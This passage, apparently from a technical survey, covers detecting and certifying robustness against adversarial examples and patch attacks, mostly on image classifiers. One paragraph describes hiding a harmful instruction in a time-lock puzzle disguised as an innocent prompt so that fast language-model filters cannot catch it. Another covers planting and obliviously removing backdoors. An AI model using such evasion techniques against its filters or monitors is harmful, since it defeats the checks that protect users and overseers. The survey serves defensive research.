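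Later results mostly fit this view. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network on the standard CIFAR-10 images alone and got 56.85% robust accuracy against a 40-step attack at 8/255. When nine tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, robust accuracy was 73.77%. The gain seems to come from more data, but if the generator learned only from the same standard images, then computing power substituted for new real data.

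More computing power during training improves robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of data. Their best network classified 74% of attacked pictures correctly at 8/255, and their formulas predict a plateau near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer match their original labels.

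Extra computation at inference is closer to what Tramèr's construction uses. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, recall that Croce and colleagues tested a group of image-classification defences that do this in 2022. None did better against adaptive attacks than an ordinary robust network, and all were slower. There is some contrary evidence for language models, as Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models resist many attacks better when they think for longer. Tramèr's presumption still seems reasonable for image classifiers.

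### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. Each detector's claim at distance ε implies an equally robust, if slow, classifier at ε/2, which Tramèr compared with the best classifier then known at that distance. Many papers gave only a hit rate and a false-positive rate, so Tramèr added up everything that could go wrong:

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error on clean inputs.

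For a 2021 detector on CIFAR-10, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44% and leave a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The sum may count a picture twice, so the claims could be even stronger. Papers that reported only an AUC had to be left out.

| Pictures and detector's budget | Year of detector | Claimed with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | 2018 | 99% | 72% |
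| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 1.7 | 2020 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 2019 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2019 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | 2018 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2019 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 2017 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The detector by Miller and colleagues, with a budget of 2.9, implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The gap was smaller for one ImageNet detector, which implied 7% against 5%. The table includes the two detectors that did not imply a better classifier, at 66% and 30%.

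Most of these detectors had faced only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case, though some inventors may have meant to claim less. But the 2021 detector had faced adaptive attacks, and its MNIST results, at least 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, were among the least believable. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could often swap one for the other, and the adaptive attack must have been far too weak.

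Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the strongest claims plausible. The 2018 detector's claimed results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. That classifier would have at least 81% at 8/255, where the RobustBench record listed by Bunzel is 75.28%. The 2020 detector's claimed results imply 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.85, while Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% at the smaller distance of 0.5.

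On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier withstands a larger share of attacks than Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network caught, and it does so without rejecting any inputs. However, adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on clean images. The 98 robust networks in Bunzel's comparison at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy 12 points below that of the best ordinary network, which has 99.5%.

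A detector seems to avoid that sacrifice, but the first theorem limits the escape. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that on certain tasks every classifier with high clean accuracy has a high robust risk at some distance ε. On those tasks a detector with the same clean accuracy must have at least the same robust risk with detection at 2ε, or the construction would produce an impossible classifier. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

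### The match among certified methods

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison between detection and classification because weak attacks cannot inflate them. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified 39% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier against perturbations of up to 4/255. A year later, Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 37% at 8/255 for a detector trained together with its classifier. When both perturbation limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

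At a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255, detection raised certified accuracy from 33% to 37%. SortNet has since exceeded 37% with no option to reject inputs.

Tramèr warns against drawing strong conclusions from the match, because unlimited computing time would help certification by letting a verifier check every possible picture in the neighbourhood. The theorems therefore don't explain why the practical methods of 2020 and 2021 came so close to a factor of two.

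### Where the theorems stop

The first proof relies on the triangle inequality, which sticker attacks don't satisfy. One sticker can turn picture x into x̂ by covering the top left corner, and another can turn x̂ into x′ by covering the bottom right, but a single sticker twice the size may not cover both corners. The argument can still be adapted to show that a detector robust to any two stickers would yield a slow classifier robust to one.

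The definitions also don't account for what an attacker doesn't know. A detector with secret weights, or one that watches for a series of similar queries, might stop real attackers even if its robust risk with detection is high. The theorems neither support nor refute such a defence. Carlini and Wagner's experiments with copied detectors are a better guide to whether it would work.

Limits on the attacker's computing power can matter a great deal in principle. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier rejects any input with an invalid signature and passes the rest to an ordinary, vulnerable classifier. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature, and forging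 one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

An attacker with unlimited time could find a harmful alteration by trying every possible signature. Because such an alteration exists, the system is almost as vulnerable as the classifier inside it by Tramèr's definition, even though it is safe against any realistic attacker. Photographs don't come with such signatures, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image recognition could benefit from computational hardness.

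### Later theory on detection and correction

A system that rejects every slightly altered picture would be a nuisance, since harmless changes occur all the time. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* treats a stricter rule, under which the system must classify alterations up to a fraction α of the budget correctly and may reject only larger ones. For tasks with two classes, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) shows that a classifier robust at

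ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

is enough, where δ sets how far the system looks around each input for a conflicting label. The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's factor of two. At α = 1 the advantage of rejection is gone.

Rejection may help more when the defender can see a whole batch of test inputs before answering, which theorists call transduction. According to *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), the number of training examples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the complexity of the class of classifiers when the defender uses rejection alone, but linearly when transduction is added.

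Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection with mitigation, in which the defender must either answer correctly or raise an alarm. For classification, they convert each into the other with little overhead. They build a detector by running the mitigating defence alongside the original network and raising an alarm when the two disagree. Each input has only one right label, so at least one of them must then be wrong. This conversion doesn't make Tramèr's slow classifier practical, because a mitigating defence may still raise an alarm instead of answering.

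When a question has many good answers, as in text generation, disagreement between two answers does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this type in which mitigation is possible and detection is not, provided certain cryptographic tools exist. Each correct answer in this task also serves as a harder question. The attacker feeds the network's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, using encryption to hide how hard the questions have become. The defender cannot tell the final question from an ordinary one, but can compute a valid answer without decrypting the question, using far fewer examples than the original training took.

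Cryptography gives a bleaker result for filters that inspect prompts before a language model sees them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. They disguise the puzzle as the random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot even detect it. They prove a similar limit for filters that reword prompts instead of rejecting them. The models in these proofs are contrived, so the results rule out a general guarantee for fast filters but don't show that any particular filter fails.

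Correction can also work when inspecting the network would not reveal the problem. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets a slight change to any input produce a wrong answer, so that no efficient test of the network's behaviour reveals it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove backdoors without detecting them. The method applies when the correct answers follow a simple enough formula, such as a linear function or a polynomial of low degree. For a linear function g with no constant term, g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r) for every r. A defender can therefore pick r at random, query the network at x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first to recover the answer at x without submitting the input the attacker prepared.

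## Classifiers that reject an input with a proof

Most detectors built so far have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. A proof would guarantee that a detector withstands every attack within one threat model, as it does for classifiers. A trainer can add a reject output to the network and prove that the network either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version of a picture that the threat model allows. Alternatively, an operator can run an ordinary certified classifier's verifier on each incoming input and reject any input it fails to certify.

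### Training with a reject output

A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs, one score per class, and returns the class with the highest score. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) added an output for rejection. An ordinary certificate shows that the right class outscores every wrong class for all inputs within the perturbation budget. With the extra output, the certificate only has to show that, for each of those inputs, either the right class or the reject output outscores every wrong class.

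Whether the correct class or the reject class scores higher can vary from one altered picture to the next, which complicates the use of interval bounds. Suppose an attacker who alters a picture of a cat can move some value t inside the network anywhere between −1 and 2. The cat score exceeds the dog score by t, and the reject score exceeds the dog score by 1 − t. Either lead can fall to −1, so bounding each lead separately can't rule out the answer "dog". But the two leads always average 0.5, so at least one is always 0.5 or more, and the network never answers "dog".

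In general, the verifier looks for a weight w between 0 and 1 for each wrong class such that

w · (right score) + (1 − w) · (reject score) − (wrong score) ≥ 0

for all values that the intervals allow. It combines the scores in the last layer's formula before bounding the result, so that opposite movements cancel, as the two t's did. According to Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, the 2021 method finds the best w exactly, by sorting and comparing a limited number of candidates. The proof can still fail for a safe picture, because the intervals are loose and a single w has to work for the whole region.

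A network that rejects everything would pass this test, so the training objective also has to reward correct answers:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_reject + λ₂ · L_clean.

L_clean is the usual training loss on clean pictures, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. L_robust is the same loss for the most harmful alteration within the budget. L_reject also uses the most harmful alteration, but it is the smaller of two losses, one for the right class and one for the reject output, so the network can reduce it by rejecting. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the losses. Nobody can calculate the most harmful alteration exactly for a large network, so training minimises upper bounds on L_robust and L_reject, which come from the intervals.

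On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network had a clean error of 55.6% and a provable error of 63.63%, so 36.37% of the test images had a proof (37% in Tramèr's comparison). The 2020 classifier of Zhang and colleagues, which certified 33% at the same budget without rejecting anything, had a clean error of 54.02%, according to Baharlouei and colleagues. The extra proofs therefore came with a loss of about 1.6 points of clean accuracy. At 16/255, the network's clean error was 66.37% and its provable error 67.92%, so most of the failures came from ordinary inaccuracy and not from attacks.

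The figures may also slightly overstate the network's robustness, because the proof doesn't require the network to accept the clean picture. On MNIST, Baharlouei and colleagues report a clean error of 4.74% for the 2021 method but an attack success rate of only 4.15%, which suggests that clean digits the network rejects count as clean errors but not as successful attacks. Robust accuracy with detection requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly, so at 8/255 it may be lower than 36.37%.

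Baharlouei and colleagues give the network several reject outputs because a single one may not capture every kind of altered image. An extra layer could have the same effect by merging several hidden reject scores into one, but interval bounds get looser with each layer. In an illustration with 400 data points, a two-layer network with two reject outputs left 13 points unproved, while a three-layer network with one reject output left 21.

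A small CIFAR-10 network did worse with ten reject outputs than with one. A few of the ten captured most of the altered images, and penalizing idle outputs solved this problem. Baharlouei and colleagues report that certified accuracy, counting rejections as successes, rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single reject output. Checking the same CIFAR-10 networks with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, added another 1% to 2%.

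Their comparison of larger networks at 8/255 is less clear. It lists a 100-step attack's success rate as 60.29% against the new network and 63.63% against the 2021 one. But 63.63% is the provable error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published. Provable error includes every picture the verifier leaves undecided, while an attack's success rate includes only the pictures on which the attack succeeds. If 60.29% is an attack result, the two numbers are not comparable.

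The Certifiable Taboo Trap, which Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2020, offers a guarantee about clean inputs rather than attacks. The network learns to keep its activations within set limits on ordinary pictures, and an input that breaks a limit triggers an alarm. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, clean inputs provably do not trigger the alarm, so any input that does is an attack, but some attacks may go undetected. The guarantee assumes that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption that a new camera could break.

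### Rejecting whatever the verifier cannot certify

The proofs for a trained reject output concern the region around a clean test image. In use, the network may receive an input that an attacker has already altered, and the operator doesn't have the original. The verifier can still examine the region around the received input.

Suppose a verifier has certified one radius around a clean input and another around its altered version, and the network gives the two inputs different labels. The certified regions cannot overlap, because the network would have to give any point in both regions two labels at once. So if the attacker has changed the label,

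r(clean) + r(observed) < distance between the two inputs ≤ ε,

where r is the certified radius. This holds for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, though not for every distance.

The operator doesn't know r(clean), which could be close to zero. But if r(observed) is at least ε, the inequality cannot hold, so the attacker has not changed the label. This also follows directly from the certificate, which shows that the network gives the same label to every input within ε of the observed one, including the clean original. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, state this as a theorem about a network that returns a label only when it has a certificate of radius ε. The theorem's only assumption about the clean input is that it lies within the budget.

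If the clean input is itself robust at radius ε/2, the observed input needs a certificate of radius only ε/2. The two radii then sum to ε, which again rules out a change of label. This is Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector, with a verifier replacing the intractable search.

Dividing the budget unevenly would also work, but it requires a larger radius at the clean input. If the clean input has a radius of ρ, a certificate of radius ε − ρ at the observed input is enough. The same rule must also accept the clean input when nobody attacks it, so the clean input needs a radius of at least max(ρ, ε − ρ), which is smallest when ρ = ε/2.

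Requiring a smaller certified radius can let a wrong answer through, as the toy network with the score 2a − b shows. Its certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by 3. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the clean input is a = 0.35, b = 0.6, which scores 0.1 and gets the correct answer "yes". The attacker can change the input to a = 0.05, b = 0.9, where the score is −0.8 and the network answers "no" with a certified radius of about 0.27. A rule that requires a radius of 0.15 accepts this wrong answer, while a rule that requires 0.3 rejects it. The half-radius guarantee does not apply here because the clean input has a certified radius of only about 0.03.

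Under the full-radius rule, an attacker within the budget can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. SortNet, for example, classifies 54.84% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and certifies 40.39% at a radius of 8/255. Without detection, attacks could cause wrong answers on up to 59.61% of the pictures, but the rule limits wrong answers to the 45.16% that SortNet already misclassifies. Robust accuracy with detection stays at 40.39%, however, because the rule rejects the other correctly classified pictures even when they are clean.

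The half-radius rule improves robust accuracy with detection, because every picture that the network classifies correctly and certifies at ε/2 counts at ε. At 16/255, SortNet would reach 40.39%, compared with at most 32.08% for the network that Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained for that budget. At 8/255, the 2020 classifier of Zhang and colleagues would reach 39%, its certified accuracy at 4/255, compared with at most 36.37% for Sheikholeslami and colleagues' network.

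Adding an alarm to an ordinary certified classifier can therefore do better on this measure than training a network with a reject output. At 8/255, though, the trained network answers 44.4% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 39% for the classifier with the alarm, and it doesn't need a verifier once in use.

### What the alarm costs

The verifier must be fast enough for the service, which rules out methods that may take 1,000 seconds per image. Mangal and colleagues recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, where the check takes a single comparison. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that such a check rejects for two networks, SortNet and CRM. CRM's training kept its Lipschitz constant small and widened the gaps between its scores. All distances in the table are ℓ2,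 and the third column follows from the half-radius argument.

| Certified radius required | Budget covered for any clean input | Budget covered if the clean input is robust at that radius | Clean pictures rejected, SortNet | Clean pictures rejected, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |

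At a budget of 1.0, the full-radius rule rejects every clean image, while the half-radius rule accepts 14% of them with SortNet and 4% with CRM.

The same experiment includes a second rule for SortNet, with much lower rejection rates of 10.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 58.5% at 0.5. The rule comes from an inequality about margins, the margin being the gap between the two highest scores. For a network with Lipschitz constant L and the ℓ2 distance,

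margin(observed) ≤ √2 · L · ε − margin(clean)

whenever the attacker has changed the label. Dividing by √2 · L gives the inequality about radii again. Since the operator doesn't know the clean margin, the rule sets it to zero, and it then rejects an input exactly when the certified radius is below ε. It should therefore reject the same pictures as the check in the table. The difference must come from how the researchers calculated the radius or the constant in each case. If the constant behind the lower rates is valid, the alarm costs only about half as much at small budgets.

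Whether the option to abstain must reduce performance on clean inputs depends on the task. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that in a two-class problem, this option can make a classifier more robust only by reducing its performance on clean inputs, whatever method the designer uses for deciding when to abstain. The paper treats classification as a statistical test in which both classes can usually produce the same observation.

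Mangal and colleagues consider tasks in which inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, and they cite evidence that standard image datasets are separated in this way. They also cite a 2023 result by Leino that every such task has a function that classifies all clean inputs correctly and that a simple Lipschitz check can certify at ε. An alarm built on this function would reject no clean inputs. The result doesn't show how to train such a network, though, and they acknowledge that approximating the function takes a larger network than robustness alone would. The table suggests that current networks are far from this ideal.

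An attacker can also use the alarm to shut down the service. Moving an input by up to ε can reduce its certified radius by as much, so under the full-radius rule only clean inputs with a radius of at least 2ε are sure to get an answer. With SortNet at a budget of 0.5, every picture has a radius below 1.0, so none is sure to get an answer after an attack. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a stronger version, in which attackers plant a backdoor that makes the system abstain on inputs they choose. The system then relies constantly on its fallback, so the harm depends on what the fallback is. A human reviewer, for instance, may be unable to handle the extra work.

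Checking each input as it arrives gives a guarantee that does not depend on the test set. Certified accuracy measured beforehand predicts performance only if the inputs in use resemble the test images. A certificate for an individual input is valid even when they do not, although a change in the inputs may increase the number of rejections.

The certificate must also apply to the classifier that gives the answer. In one test on CIFAR-10, an alarm based on randomized smoothing caught only 53% of attacks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and rejected 60.2% of clean pictures. The missed attacks do not contradict the theorem, because the certificates applied to the majority vote over noisy copies of each picture. The attacks had fooled an ordinary network, and the vote may well have been right. The theorem protects a system only if it returns that vote.

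### Alarms for ordinary networks

For most trained networks, the Lipschitz bounds that one can calculate are far too large to be useful. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses a local estimate instead. The detector attacks the observed input, measures how quickly the margin shrinks, and uses that rate to decide whether the margin is too small for the declared budget. On ImageNet this took 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per image, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomized smoothing.

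With a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack in the main tests. They also rejected about 15% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, 30% at 0.1, and 93% at 0.5. With an adversarially trained network, one detector's false-positive rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

Depending on the budget and the detector, 62% to 83% of the successful attacks on the standard network counted as "formally certified", a much weaker guarantee than the full-radius rule gives. An attack counts if the local estimate is at least as large as a rate calculated from the attacked picture and the clean original. An operator has only the picture that arrived, and so cannot tell which rejections have the guarantee. If the estimate is too low, an attack may pass without warning.

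An adaptive attack searched for altered pictures with the largest possible margin for a wrong class. None evaded the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. These results are encouraging but do not replace a proof, and the attack did not try to lower the estimate itself, an obvious target for someone who knows how the detector works.

### Whether a certificate can reveal an attack

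Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked an input. It gives a distance within which the network's label stays the same, but that label may be wrong. The distance may be how far a clean picture is from the nearest adversarial input, or how far a picture that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class is from the right one. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which lets it certify every input even though the certificates are useless.

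The inequality about radii gives part of the answer. An altered input with the wrong label can have a certificate only if the attacker has moved it farther than the certified radius. In the earlier example, the attacker moved the clean input a = 0.3, b = 0.8 to a = 0.6, b = 0.5, a change of 0.3 in each value. The clean input has a radius of about 0.07 and the altered one about 0.23, which add up to the distance of 0.3. With a budget of 0.3, the full-radius rule would have rejected the altered input because its radius is smaller than the budget.

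Cullen and colleagues accept that the label will not change if the attacker stays within the certified distance, but they reply that this doesn't show that the label is correct or that nobody has altered the input. Both points are true, but the second matters little for the answer itself. If an attacker changes a picture and the label stays the same, the service gives the answer it would have given anyway. Mangal and colleagues conclude that an input with a certificate "is not an adversarial example", by which they mean that it gets the same label as the original, so they agree with Cullen and colleagues about the mathematics.

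The full-radius rule gives no protection beyond the budget, which an attacker can exceed with a larger change or a different kind of change. Cullen and colleagues' conversion between distances shows that an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. SortNet's alarm rejected 86% of clean pictures at that ℓ2 radius, yet such an alarm still leaves most of the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 uncovered.

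The rule also cannot correct a wrong prediction on a clean input. A classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies the theorem, since no attack can change its output. Any claim about the alarm therefore has to be accompanied by clean accuracy, which is often low for certified networks.

The alarm is a poor way to identify attackers. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the only reliable information a certification method currently offers is the absence of a certificate, but that absence reveals little about its cause. Suppose again that 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and that the alarm catches them all but also rejects 22% of clean inputs, the rate for SortNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. An operator can justify rejecting an uncertified input as a precaution, but not accusing its sender of an attack.

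The radius may still help identify adversarial inputs. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that correctly classified inputs have much larger radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial inputs, and proposes using this difference to check inputs as they arrive. Cullen and colleagues consider this pattern plausible, because adversarial inputs tend to lie near the boundary between classes, but stress that no theory guarantees it. An attacker who can change the input more can move it farther past the boundary and obtain a larger radius.

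The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler and colleagues, 2025) describes an error in a certifier by Leino and colleagues for networks with known Lipschitz constants. When all the output scores were equal, the certifier certified the input as robust at any radius, although the correct radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. This worked on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the program.

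According to Cullen and colleagues, publishing the radii is also risky because it shows attackers where adversarial inputs can and cannot be. Under the full-radius rule with a correct verifier, an attacker within the budget cannot use this knowledge to change an answer, because the theorem covers every alteration, however it was found, but could use it to find inputs that are easy to push into rejection. Publishing the radii is more dangerous under the half-radius rule, because it reveals which clean inputs have radii below ε/2 and so lack protection, like the toy input with a radius of 0.03. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A public service can follow this advice by returning only an answer or a rejection, though the sender of a rejected input still learns that its radius was below the threshold.

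## Adversarial stickers: a proof of the right label or a proof of a warning

An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera can rarely change every colour value it records. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would require altering everything in the camera's view or breaking into the system. Gluing a printed pattern to a road sign is much easier. The usual threat model for such sticker attacks lets the attacker repaint one square anywhere in the picture, and the budget is the size of the square. A common choice is 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, or about 2% of the area.

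Certificates for small changes are nearly useless against stickers. Turning one black pixel white is the largest possible ℓ∞ change, so an ℓ∞ budget that allowed for stickers would let the attacker replace the whole picture. A 32×32-pixel sticker holds 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can change each by at least 0.5, up or down. The most extreme sticker therefore has an ℓ2 size of at least 27.7, while the ImageNet certificates described earlier reach 1.5 at most. Certificates against stickers, in turn, don't protect against faint changes spread over the whole picture.

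Still, researchers have certified a much larger share of ImageNet pictures against stickers than against an ℓ2 change of 1. A sticker leaves most of the picture untouched, and the defender can use that.

### Two things to prove

Let x be a clean picture, A(x) the set of all versions of x with one sticker of the allowed size, and g the label that the system returns. Certified recovery means that

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x),

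so no sticker can change the label. Certified detection means that

g(x′) = g(x), or the system issues a warning, for every x′ in A(x).

A warning works as a rejection, so the operator can discard the picture or pass it to a person. Neither definition requires the clean picture's label to be right, but certified accuracy does.

### Masking

Most methods for certified detection mask one area of the picture at a time and classify each masked copy. The defender chooses the masks so that any sticker of the given size lies entirely inside at least one.

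In a picture of 6 × 6 pixels, a 2 × 2 sticker can start in any of columns 1 to 5 and any of rows 1 to 5, which makes 25 positions. A 4 × 4 mask over columns 1 to 4 covers stickers that start in column 1, 2 or 3, and a mask over columns 3 to 6 covers those that start in column 3, 4 or 5. The same is true of the rows, so four masks, one in each corner, cover all 25 positions.

Suppose the picture shows a stop sign, and the network labels the clean picture and all four masked copies "stop". An attacker adds a sticker that changes the picture's label to "speed limit". One of the four masks hides the sticker completely. With that mask applied, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the network still labels that copy "stop". The defender doesn't know which mask this is, but sees that the labels of the picture and its four copies don't all match, and issues a warning. To prevent the warning,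 the attacker would have to make all five labels match. Because one of them is always "stop", the picture's own label would also have to be "stop", and the attack would have failed.

This proof works for any classifier, even if the attacker knows the network and the masks. Running the network on four masked copies covers 25 positions, each with about 8 × 10²⁸ possible colour stickers. The defender certifies a clean picture by checking that every masked copy gets the right label. In use, the detector makes the same comparison on each incoming picture.

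In each direction, a sticker p pixels wide has n − p + 1 possible positions on a picture n pixels wide, and a mask w pixels wide covers w − p + 1 of them. A 32-pixel sticker on a 224-pixel picture therefore has 193 positions in each direction. With six masks per direction, or 36 in all, each mask must be 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture. Using two per direction would reduce the number of masked copies to four, but each mask would hide about a third of the picture.

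Minority Reports, an early masking detector from 2020, would have taken almost a month to process ImageNet. PatchCensor, which Huang, Ma and Li published in 2023, made the method practical with vision transformers. In *CrossCert* (2024), Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested PatchCensor on ImageNet with stickers covering 2% of the picture and measured a clean accuracy of 81.83% and a certified accuracy of 66.21%. The gap of 15.6 percentage points consists of pictures that were labelled correctly but had at least one masked copy with a different label, and PatchCensor warns about these pictures even when they are clean. ViP, a 2022 detector with the same test, reached a certified accuracy of 73.98%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that much of the difference came from pretraining, because ViP's network had first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures.

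### Recovering the label with a second mask

An operator who gets only a warning still doesn't know what the sign says. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) works out the right label with up to two rounds of masking. It first classifies copies of the image that each have one mask applied, and if they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label and classifies it with every mask added in turn. If all the doubly masked versions of one copy get the same label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority copy passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

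Suppose the network labels the clean sign "stop" under any one or two masks. After the attack, the copy whose mask hides the sticker still gets "stop", and keeps that label under every second mask. In any copy labelled "speed limit", the sticker must be at least partly exposed. One of the second masks hides it and changes the label back to "stop", so the copy fails the test. A wrong label in the minority can therefore never pass. If "stop" is in the minority, the copy with the hidden sticker passes and PatchCleanser returns "stop".

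A recovery certificate is harder to get because the network has to recognise the object with two areas missing. In the 6 × 6 example, masks in opposite corners hide 28 of the 36 pixels. With 36 masks, the certificate also depends on the labels of 666 copies (36 with one mask and 630 with two), compared with 36 for detection. In the CrossCert experiments, PatchCleanser certified 57.83% of ImageNet pictures at a sticker size of 2%, with a clean accuracy of 81.79%.

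Two masks can also hide two separate stickers, so masking can guarantee detection of two stickers on the same pictures where it can guarantee recovery from one. This fits the sticker version of Tramèr's argument, although the original theorem does not apply because stickers violate the triangle inequality.

### CrossCert: a proof that there will be no warning

A masking detector warns whenever masked copies of a picture get different labels, even if the system could have recovered the right one. An attacker who only wants to cause warnings therefore has to change the label of just one masked copy. CrossCert can prove for some pictures that no sticker will change the label or trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a passport gate that should let a traveller through even if an injury or some object hides part of the face.

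CrossCert runs two recovery methods. One is a slightly modified PatchCleanser, and the other cuts the picture into many small pieces, classifies each piece and takes a vote. If a sticker can touch at most Δ pieces, it can move at most Δ votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2Δ. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label, and it warns if the vote gives a different label or if PatchCleanser fell back on the majority label.

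If both methods certify a clean picture and agree on its label, no sticker can change either method's label, so they still agree. The modified PatchCleanser applies the second round of masks to all copies, not only those in the minority, which ensures that a certified picture never reaches the fallback. Certified detection requires only that no sticker, wherever the attacker places it, could push both methods to the same wrong label without setting off the fallback warning.

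| Pictures and sticker size | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified recovery | Right label and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 81.73% | 67.84% | 61.86% | 44.68% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 81.79% | 63.15% | 57.83% | 39.52% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 81.55% | 59.51% | 54.63% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 98.70% | 91.57% | 88.71% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 92.48% | 73.18% | 68.57% | 39.07% |

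CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The results depend heavily on the underlying network. The table shows results for vision transformers. With an older convolutional network, the last figure for CIFAR-100 falls from 39.07% to 8.65%, possibly because of poorly chosen training settings. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images took 41 hours, or about three seconds each, and PatchCleanser accounted for five sixths of that time.

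CrossCert's figures for certified detection are not quite comparable with PatchCensor's, because CrossCert can warn about a clean picture that it has certified, and the study's four measures do not include the false-positive rate. Robust accuracy with detection requires an answer for the clean picture. At a sticker size of 2%, the share of ImageNet pictures that meet this standard is somewhere between 39.52% and 63.15%.

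### HiCert: pictures whose masked copies disagree

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, December 2025), from the same group, addresses the pictures that simple masking cannot certify. One example is a 50 km/h speed limit sign that the network classifies correctly, although it classifies some of the masked copies as 100. An attacker who places a sticker in the area covered by one of those masks may be able to make the network classify the whole picture and every masked copy as 100. The labels would then all match, so the detector would give no warning.

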